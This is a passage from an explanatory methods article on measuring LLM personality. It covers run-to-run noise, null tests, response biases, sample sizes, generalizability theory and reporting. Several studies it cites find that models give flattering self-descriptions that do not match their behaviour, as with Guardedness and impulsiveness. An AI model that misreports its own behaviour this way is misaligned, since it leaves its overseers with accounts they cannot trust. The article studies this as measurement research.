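| Old snapshot, second week | 3.46 | 4.02 |
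| New snapshot | 3.80 | 4.15 |

1. The two samples from the old snapshot differ by 0.06 and 0.08. With an SD of 0.30, the difference between two averages of 20 runs has a standard error of 0.09, so these gaps are about as large as chance would produce. There is no sign that anything else changed between the weeks.
2. The researcher can therefore pool the old runs, which gives averages of 3.43 and 4.06. The difference between an average of 40 runs and one of 20 has a standard error of 0.08.
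3. Extraversion rose by 0.37, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.53. This is a real difference between the snapshots.
4. Agreeableness rose by 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.25. This could be noise.

The Agreeableness result does not show that the update left Agreeableness unchanged. Kaplan recommends reporting how large a change could have gone undetected, based on the smallest range symmetric around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. Here the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.23, so the researcher can report that any change is probably smaller than 0.23 points in either direction. Whether a change of that size matters depends on how the score will be used.

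The null test can also reveal noise that the run-to-run SD misses. Suppose the old snapshot averaged 3.40 for Extraversion in the first week and 3.70 in the second. That gap is more than three standard errors, so something besides ordinary sampling must have changed the scores, such as the item order or the service around the model. The successor's score of 3.80 would then be unremarkable, because the old snapshot's score had moved almost as far without an update.

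This is why the two null samples should be as far apart in time as the samples before and after the update. Kaplan found that readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances, even though it was an open model on rented hardware. If both snapshots are available at once, researchers can largely avoid the problem by alternating runs of the old and new snapshots on the same days.

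A finding of no change also applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan gave an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, extra training on medical advice, three-quarters of which was harmful. With reasoning on, the model scored 1.2 points lower on the resource questions than a version trained on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, it scored 30.4 points lower. A researcher who compares two versions only with reasoning on could miss a change that affects users who turn reasoning off.

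### When the old model is gone

All of these comparisons need data from the old version, and providers regularly withdraw models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists models with their shutdown dates and recommended replacements. In May 2026, for example, the company gave notice that it would shut down gpt-5.2-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest. After a shutdown, nobody outside the company can rerun the model to check a published score or measure how noisy that score was.

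*Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT* gave ChatGPT the same political tests as an earlier study and got very different results. On one test, ChatGPT scored 2.8% right-wing, compared with about 30% left-wing in the earlier study. The earlier study had mainly used the 9 January 2023 version, and the new one used the 1 March version. By 15 May the January version was no longer available, so the new study could not determine whether the update, noise or a difference in procedure had caused the gap.

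Saved answers can partly replace a withdrawn model. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares Grok 3 in February with Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 is no longer available, so the comparison was possible only because the February conversations had survived in an archive. But as Metaxa and Engler point out, researchers cannot find out later how a model would have answered a question that nobody asked at the time.

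The number of runs in the archive also matters. With 50 runs of the same questionnaire, a later researcher can calculate the run-to-run SD, split the runs into halves for a rough null test, and compare them with a new model's runs. A single run isn't enough to estimate the noise in its score, but if the model is open, researchers who keep a copy of the weights and software can repeat the test at any time.

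## Does a repeatable score show a stable trait?

If a model scores between 3.9 and 4.1 for Extraversion in each of 100 runs, the cause could be a stable trait, since the scale is meant to measure Extraversion. But a tendency to agree with every statement, or to pick the last option in the list, would also produce similar scores in every run.

### How a fixed bias produces a steady score

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe each answer as a combination of a trait, a bias and noise:

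$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$, $m$ is the midpoint of the answer scale, and $\theta_i$ is the trait. The bias $b_i$ is a preference for high or low numbers regardless of what the item says, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-worded item and −1 for a reverse-worded one. The trait and the bias are the same in every run, so more runs cannot separate them.

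Reverse-worded items can separate them, because the trait moves the answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions and the bias moves them in the same direction. If $F$ and $R$ are the average raw answers to the forward and reverse-worded items, the estimates are

$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{F-R}{2}, \qquad \hat b = \frac{F+R}{2} - m$$

The table compares a model that answers 4 to every item with three other invented models that also have a run-to-run SD of zero.

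| "Start conversations" | "Keep in the background" | Estimated trait | Estimated bias | Score from both items | Score from first item only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | +1 | 4 | 5 |

The first model's score depends on how many of the items are reverse-worded. Its score of 3 looks like moderate extraversion, but it would score 4.0 on a scale with no reverse-worded items and 3.5 on one where a quarter of the items are reverse-worded.

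A person might start conversations and still keep in the background at parties, so agreeing with both statements proves little. The same pattern across dozens of items is much harder to explain as personality.

### How common such biases are

In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked language models 693 yes/no questions from 39 questionnaires at a temperature of zero, then asked each question again with its meaning reversed. A consistent model should switch its answer every time. A model answering at random would switch half the time, and one that always says yes would never switch. Ten of the 15 models they compared did about as well as random answering or worse.

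A model that always answers "Yes" would also get a perfect score on another of Shu and colleagues' tests, which listed "No" before "Yes", because its answer would not change. They warn that a high score on such a test can reflect a habit of answering positively. The models they tested are now very old, and the larger ones, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, handled negation better. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found a similar problem on a 50-item Big Five test, where models often agreed with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted".

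A preference for one answer position can also produce repeatable scores. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. When they reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. Most models kept at least 75% of their answers when only the punctuation at the end of the prompt changed, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Repeating a questionnaire with the options always in the same order would not reveal this effect.

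Meyer and colleagues have the best estimate of how much bias contributes to differences between models. They gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five inventory at temperature zero, with each item in a fresh conversation, and compared the results with those of about 21,000 people. For each trait, they correlated respondents' average answers to the forward-worded items with their average answers to the reverse-worded ones. Among people, the correlations were between −.69 and −.82, as expected if those who agree with "I worry about things" tend to disagree with "I keep my cool". Among models, they were between +.61 and +.81.

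If $\rho$ is this correlation and the averages contain little noise, bias accounts for a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variance between respondents. For Neuroticism, this share is 9% among people and 84% among models. Across all five traits, it ranges from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models. Five models each gave a single number to all 300 items, but without them the correlations for models are still between +.55 and +.74.

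These shares describe differences between models, so even a small bias would dominate if the models all had nearly the same traits. Meyer and colleagues found that the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint, which counts against the explanation that training gave them all the same friendly personality. A better reason for caution is that 46 of the 56 models were open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The ten commercial models had about half as much bias on average, though still more than twice as much as the average person.

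Bias also inflated internal consistency. On scales with few or no reverse-worded items, alpha ranged from .85 to .96 across the models. On balanced scales, the items barely correlated and alpha could be negative.

Models can also be biased towards rejecting the answer a question proposes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models to classify mostly legal texts, using several wordings of each question. In English, GPT-4o chose the second option (such as "void" instead of "valid") 1,265 times out of 3,394, but said no 2,145 times when asked whether the first option was correct. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no", whatever it means, but the counts better fit a bias towards rejecting the first option. When asked whether it disagreed with the first option, GPT-4o said no only 1,476 times, while answers consistent with its original choices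 would have included 2,129 noes. The other four models shifted in the same direction. No clear pattern appeared in German or Polish, so a bias measured in one language may not carry over to another.

### A flattering self-description

Balanced wording does not rule out every explanation other than a trait. A model trained to make a good impression may agree that it is considerate and disagree that it is rude. This would count as a trait under the formulas above because the answers go in opposite directions.

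*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) tested 244 models from 49 families with a Big Five inventory. The inventory is supposed to measure five separate traits, but four of them correlated at .92 or higher and effectively merged into one. Comparisons of models with and without instruction training suggested that this training had moved scores towards socially desirable traits. A general tendency towards flattering self-description would fit both results.

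Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores, so a Big Five score reveals little about how one model differs from another. As with a low ICC, this does not show that any model's score was unsteady. Zierahn and colleagues also found that the original items, written for humans, did not describe language models adequately, but that adapted items could.

### Do repeatable self-reports predict behaviour?

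If a score reflects a trait, it should help predict what the model does outside the questionnaire. Contreras tested this with items written for chatbots, so that irrelevant questions, such as those about parties, could not explain a poor result. The 25 models gave highly repeatable self-reports, and each answered 20 ordinary user requests five times. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 of the 2,500 replies on the same five traits.

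The ceiling that a test's reliability puts on its correlations is lower still when the other measure is noisy too. If the errors in the two measures are independent, the observed correlation is

$$r_{xy} = \rho_T\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |r_{xy}| \le \sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

Here $\rho_T$ is the correlation between the true scores, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the two reliabilities. The inequality is called the attenuation bound. The ceilings in the table are based on an assumed reliability of .98 for the self-reports.

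| Scale | Reliability of human ratings | Highest possible correlation | Observed correlation | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .47 | .68 | .18 | .26 |
| Deference | .31 | .55 | −.10 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | .62 | .78 | −.14 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .50 | .70 | .10 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .31 | .55 | .40 | .71 |

The observed correlations between the models' self-reports and people's ratings average .09, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18. Noisy ratings do not fully explain this, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow much higher correlations. Guardedness (caution and refusals) is the clearest case. People's ratings of it were the most reliable of the five, so the models did seem to differ in caution, but their self-reports did not reflect those differences. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded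 than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

More runs can make a score more reliable, which raises the ceiling on its correlation with another measure. They don't make the score predictive, as guardedness also shows. If the self-report reliability of guardedness had been only .30, the ceiling would have been .43, and a strong relationship could have gone unnoticed. At the actual reliability of .98, the ceiling is .78. Perfect reliability would raise it only to .79 and would not strengthen the observed correlation of −.14.

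Verbosity, which covers unrequested disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help, is the partial exception at .40, but with only 25 models its interval runs from −.18 to .70. The study is therefore much better evidence against a strong average relationship than for or against any one scale. It also used only 20 requests, and a wider range might have produced more of the relevant behaviour.

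*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) also found a gap between consistent self-reports and behaviour. Instruction training reduced the variability of Big Five self-reports by 40%, but only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour in tasks such as a gambling game were statistically significant. Of those significant links, 52% went in the direction expected from human research, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of all links, significant or not, went in the expected direction, but no other model's result was clearly above chance.

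Jung and colleagues found that models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores, as in humans. But the scores did not predict bias in reference letters or housing advice, and some correlations were negative. The researchers suggest that a blunt statement about women may trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. Agreement between two questionnaires is weak evidence of a trait if the same training shapes the answers to both.

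### Varied answers can come from a stable tendency

A model can have a stable disposition even if its answers have low repeatability, because the stable property can be the probability of each answer, as with the undecided Mr Brown. Suppose one model recommends the assertive option in 70% of its replies to a question, and another does so in 30%. Two replies from the same model would match only 58% of the time. But if nothing changes, the first model will still recommend the assertive option about 70% of the time next month, and 20 replies from each model would usually be enough to tell them apart.

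In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) sampled 20 replies to each of about 2,300 requests for advice and calculated how often a model recommended the action that expressed a trait such as empathy or impulsiveness. Even on dilemmas that divided people evenly, more than 90% of a model's replies typically recommended the same action. The 25 models' advice was highly repeatable, but their self-reports predicted it poorly. Many described themselves as not impulsive but recommended impulsive actions.

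On this view, poor retest results are weaker evidence that a model lacks a disposition. Bodroža and colleagues, for example, tested models on two occasions, which cannot distinguish a model whose tendencies changed from one with a stable but widely spread distribution of answers. But repeatable scores still don't establish a trait, because a model with a 70% chance of saying yes to any statement also has a stable distribution.

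Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, used repetition to look for something more specific than a general bias. Ten open models rated over 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how positive or how concrete each word is, five times each. Kriegmair and Wulff then separated four sources of variation:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}$$

For word $i$, model $j$ and repetition $k$, $\mu$ is the overall average, $\tau_i$ is the word's effect shared across models, $\beta_j$ is the model's general tendency to rate high or low, and $\epsilon_{ijk}$ is noise. The remaining term, $\iota_{ij}$, is the effect specific to that model and word. It accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, and can be separated from noise only with repeated ratings.

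A model's unusual reactions on one quality were also easier to predict from its own reactions on the other 13 than from other models' reactions. This is better evidence of individuality than a repeatable total score, but it is not conclusive. $\beta_j$ only accounts for a uniform shift in all ratings, so a model that uses the ends of the scale more than other models do would also appear to have its own reactions to particular words. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the patterns predict behaviour.

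### What else would count as evidence

Stability over time is only one of six characteristics of a personality trait in Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*. A trait should also be an internal factor, hold across situations, distinguish individuals, influence behaviour and give a suitable description of the respondent. They conclude that language models fully meet none of the six. Whether a score reflects an internal factor is hard to establish from answers alone, but researchers can test much of the rest:

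- Opposite statements should get opposite answers, on a scale with roughly equal numbers of forward and reverse-worded items.
- The score should survive paraphrased items, reversed answer options and different kinds of conversation.
- Differences between models should be larger than the noise and remain after the researcher has estimated each model's bias.
- The score should predict behaviour that people or objective measures assess. Ratings by other language models are a weaker check. In Contreras's study, self-reported Responsiveness correlated at .53 with ratings by language models but only .18 with ratings by people.

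Even Verbosity, the most promising of Contreras's five scales, has not passed these tests. It kept few reverse-worded items, so a bias towards high numbers could have raised some models' scores. Self-reported Verbosity correlated at only .12 with the number of words the models wrote. The study did not test paraphrases. When Contreras replaced the agreement ratings with multiple-choice scenarios about the same kinds of behaviour, the models' new ranking was unrelated to the original one. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models, twice as many as the study had.

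## How many runs are needed, and what should be reported?

The number of runs a study needs depends on what the researchers want to claim. Stating one model's score usually takes fewer runs than showing that two models differ or that an update changed a score. A claim about how a model answers in general also needs several prompts, however many runs each prompt gets.

### One model's score

If a score has a run-to-run SD of $s$, the average of $n$ independent runs has a standard error of

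$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between that average and the expected score. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the average, or somewhat more with few runs, because the SD is then only a rough estimate. The table assumes an SD of 0.15.

| Runs | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.067 | ±0.19 |
| 10 | 0.047 | ±0.11 |
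| 20 | 0.034 | ±0.07 |
| 100 | 0.015 | ±0.03 |

Ten runs show roughly where this model stands on a five-point scale, but they don't justify reporting its score to two decimal places.

Claims about stability need more runs than claims about the average. If five runs have an SD of 0.15, the true run-to-run SD could plausibly be from 0.09 to 0.43. With 30 runs and the same SD, the range is 0.12 to 0.20.

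Lowering the temperature would usually reduce the SD, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing this just to reduce noise. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so the expected scores have a variance of 1/12. At a temperature of zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance triples to 1/4. This removes the noise between runs but makes the average score depend more on which questions the test contains.

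### A difference or a change

To compare two models, a researcher has to choose the smallest difference worth detecting, $\delta$. The number of runs needed from each model is then

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the two run-to-run SDs. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$), the $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points when both SDs are 0.15 requires 36 runs per model, since 7.85 × 0.045 / 0.01 = 35.3. Raising the power to 90% would require 48 runs per model.

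| Run-to-run SD | To detect 0.05 | To detect 0.1 | To detect 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 142 | 36 | 9 |
| 0.30 | 566 | 142 | 36 |
| 0.37 | 860 | 215 | 54 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small, so it is safer to add one or two to the 9.

The number of runs needed can vary widely within one study. In Sakai and colleagues' results, GPT-4o and GPT-5 differed by 0.05 points on Extraversion, which would take about 676 runs of each model to confirm. Confirming their 0.57-point difference on Conscientiousness would take about five runs of each.

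Testing five traits in a Big Five inventory also gives five chances of a false alarm. *evalci* (2026) describes a model-comparison library that corrects for every comparison made, not only those a researcher chooses to report. A simple correction is to test each trait at the 1% level, which would raise the number of runs needed from 36 to 53.

The same formula applies to a change after an update, as long as the old version can still be run. If it has been withdrawn and only five of its runs remain, the standard error of the change cannot fall below 0.15/√5, or 0.067, however many times the researcher runs the new version. Kaplan puts the smallest change that a test detects with 80% power at 2.8 standard errors, which here is at least 0.19 points. The formula also assumes that runs of an unchanged model differ only by chance, which a null test checks.

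### Why more runs cannot replace more prompts

All of these calculations describe one fixed prompt. If the claim is about how the model answers in general, the wording of the prompt is another source of error. For $P$ wordings with $R$ runs each, the standard error of the overall average is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{PR}}$$

where $\sigma_p$ is the SD of the expected score between wordings and $\sigma_r$ is the run-to-run SD. Suppose these are 0.20 and 0.15, and the researcher can afford 100 runs.

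| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.065 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.025 |

With one wording, more runs reduce only the second term, so even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 0.20. Using each wording once gives the most precise average, but separating the two kinds of variation requires running at least some wordings more than once.

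Running a single prompt more times can make the reported result more misleading. After ten runs, a researcher who ignores the effect of wording would report an interval of ±0.11, which would contain the average over all wordings about 40% of the time. After 100 runs, the interval would narrow to about ±0.03 and would contain that average only 12% of the time.

The narrow interval is still correct for a claim about that exact prompt. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction for test questions. A model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions needs different error bars from its accuracy on all similar questions, and two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Similarly, a score on one 44-item inventory may be very precise, but a claim about Extraversion in general also depends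 on which items the inventory contains.

### How far scores move between prompts

*On the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* is an early study of how prompts affect a personality test, and still one of the largest. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) gave each of four models the 44-item Big Five Inventory once in each of 2,500 settings, at a temperature of zero. The settings were all the combinations of five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of answer label and two answer orders.

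| Model | SD across settings, lowest to highest of five traits |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.38 to 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.46 to 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.72 to 0.87 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that various models are satisfactorily reliable, partly because GPT-3.5's scores varied less than those of a human sample, whose SDs were 0.7 to 0.9. They ran this test only on GPT-3.5, and GPT-4-Turbo's scores varied about as much as the human ones. The human SDs also include differences between people. One person's retest error is much smaller, about 0.38 points for Extraversion by the earlier estimate. GPT-3.5's Extraversion score varied by 0.43 across settings and GPT-4-Turbo's by 0.82, although the models were tested in ten languages and the people were not.

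A few broken prompts may cause much of the spread in GPT-4-Turbo's scores. Huang and colleagues classed 5.6% of its settings as outliers. For GPT-3.5, nearly all the outliers came from prompts in Arabic or Chinese that used numerals and listed the options in descending order, so that 1 meant "strongly agree". If GPT-4-Turbo scored 4.7 for Conscientiousness in most settings, but its answers were reversed in 5.6% of them, giving 1.3, its mean would be 4.51 and its SD 0.78, very close to the actual 4.50 and 0.80. The same reversals can't explain the SD of 0.87 for Openness, because the mean was 3.77 and a reversed score would be too close to it.

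Before using a prompt SD to plan a study, researchers should check whether it comes from many small shifts or a few misread scales. More wordings will average out the small shifts, but a prompt that the model misreads needs fixing or removing. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) measures how far answers to single items move when only one prompt component changes. It uses every combination of five versions of four components, which gives 625 prompts for one item and persona.

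### Generalizability theory

The calculation with wordings and runs is a simple case of generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. The theory treats a score as one sample from all the measurements a researcher could have made. Conditions that vary between those measurements, such as wordings, items and runs, are called facets. A generalizability study estimates how much variance each facet contributes, and a decision study uses those estimates to predict how precise other designs would be.

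If the aim is to tell models apart, the generalizability coefficient is

$$G = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{mp}^2/P + \sigma_r^2/(PR)}$$

Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between models, and $\sigma_{mp}^2$ reflects how much the effect of a wording differs from model to model. A wording that raises every model's score equally does not change their ranking, so it has no effect on $G$. It still adds error to a statement about one model's score.

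When runs are the only facet, $G$ is an ICC for an average of several runs. It equals $kr/[1+(k-1)r]$, the formula given earlier, where $k$ is the number of runs and $r$ is the reliability of a single run. Psychologists call this the Spearman-Brown formula. If one run has a reliability of .60, the average of five runs has a reliability of 3/3.4, or .88, and a sixth run would raise it to .90. These figures apply only to the prompt the researcher repeated.

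In Hung's study of models' preferences, adding more types of prompt would help more than repeating each type more often. Doubling the five repeats of each type would raise the earlier coefficient of .348 only to .378, while doubling the five types would raise it to .516 with the same number of requests. Ten types used once each would do as well as five types used five times each, with 40% of the requests. By the same variance estimates, even endless repeats of a single type could not raise the coefficient above about .12.

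Other sources can contribute more variance than the wording of the prompt. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applied generalizability theory to several tasks that use language models. On a safety benchmark, the choice of judge (the model that grades other models' answers) accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, about 80% came from the choice of questions and 2.7% from the prompts.

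The prompts' low share on the knowledge test, 2.7%, depends on Messing's decision to leave out a fifth prompt, which did not tell the model to answer with a letter. Many replies to that prompt ran on until they were cut off, and counting them as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Messing requires different wordings to keep the task and answer format the same. A questionnaire study needs a similar rule, or its prompt SD may mostly measure formatting failures.

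In two of the applications, standard errors that ignored judges and prompts were 53% to 70% too small, so the correct ones were roughly two to three times as large. In real data, Messing also found that 95% intervals for scores from one judge and one prompt were reasonably accurate with 100 comparisons between chatbots, but with 2,000 comparisons they contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. Messing therefore advises readers to treat an interval based only on reruns as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

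None of these tasks was a personality questionnaire, and the shares of variance due to prompts and to repeated runs can differ even between two scores from the same task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of models' ideas, and repeated runs explained 11%. For the number of ideas, repeated runs explained 34%. Researchers therefore need a small pilot study with their own questionnaire. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) is a useful example because it measures the SD over 10 seeds and the SD over 30 prompt variants separately for each question.

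Three wordings are too few for such a pilot. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports simulations in which a reliability coefficient estimated from three wordings ranged from .667 to .988, even after excluding the most extreme 10% of results.

Trying several prompts and publishing only one creates a different error. If the scores from ten wordings have an SD of 0.20 and a researcher reports only the highest, that score will be about 0.31 points too high on average. Running the chosen wording more times would not correct this.

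### Paired comparisons and independent observations

Two models that answer the same items should be compared item by item. Suppose model A's expected answers to four items are 4.6, 3.1, 2.4 and 3.9, and model B's are each 0.2 lower. If a researcher treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, the difference of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.68, because the items differ so much from one another. A paired analysis first subtracts B's answer from A's on each item. The difference is 0.2 every time, and its standard error is zero. In general,

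$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

so pairing helps whenever both models tend to score high on the same items. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) likewise recommends reporting confidence intervals for differences, because comparisons within an item cancel shared noise.

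Wordings can be paired too. If two model versions each answer ten wordings ten times, with the same SDs as before, and the effects of the wordings on the two versions correlate at .8, pairing by wording reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.092 to 0.045. Pairing by run number doesn't reduce it, because the seventh run of one model in a fresh conversation has no connection with the seventh run of the other.

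The opposite mistake is to count every answer as an independent observation. On the earlier ten-item scale, each answer had an SD of 0.60, and correlation between answers raised the SD of the scale score to 0.37. Twenty runs produce 200 answers, and dividing 0.60 by the square root of 200 gives a standard error of 0.042. But there are only 20 independent scale scores, so the correct standard error is 0.082. Calculating one scale score per run and using the SD of those scores avoids the mistake.

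Miller found a larger gap on a reading test with several questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Paraphrases of the same question are related in the same way, so Kaplan keeps them together when estimating uncertainty.

### What to report

*A Reporting Checklist for Large Language Models in Behavioural Science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) presents *GUIDE-LLM*, a general checklist that also covers studies in which the models are the subject. It includes most of the settings below, but not the order of questionnaire items, the distribution of scores or an SD.

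- Dated model version and dates of testing: an alias may later point to a different model.
- Access route: a chat app, an intermediary and the provider's API can add different system prompts, memories or routing, even under the same model name.
- Temperature and seed, or a statement that the provider controls them: a run-to-run SD applies only to the sampling settings that produced it.
- Reasoning setting: Kaplan found a large change that appeared only with reasoning switched off.
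- Items per call, and whether earlier answers stayed in the context: readers need this to judge whether the answers within a run are independent.
- Item order: GPT-3.5's mean Extraversion in Huang and colleagues' test was 4.11 in the original order and 3.94 in random orders. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is larger than many effects that researchers would want to detect.
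- Number of runs and prompts, including prompts that the researchers tried and dropped: readers can't calculate a standard error without the first two, or detect selective reporting without the third.
- Refusals and other unusable answers, for each model and prompt: in Hung's study, GPT-5.6 gave a usable answer every time and Claude Opus 4.8 only 63% of the time, so a comparison of the remaining answers could be misleading. If a model refuses an item in every run, its SD is undefined, not zero.
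- Full distribution of scores, ideally with the raw answers: a model that scores 2.7 in half its runs and 3.3 in the other half can have the same mean and SD as one whose scores cluster around 3.0. Two separate clusters may mean that the model interprets the questions in two ways, or that the service is using two different systems.
- An SD in scale points beside any reliability coefficient: in a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, a judge gave 20 replies the same scores twice, for a coefficient of 1.000. It would have been 1.000 however poor the judge was, and a coefficient near zero can likewise come from answers that hardly changed.
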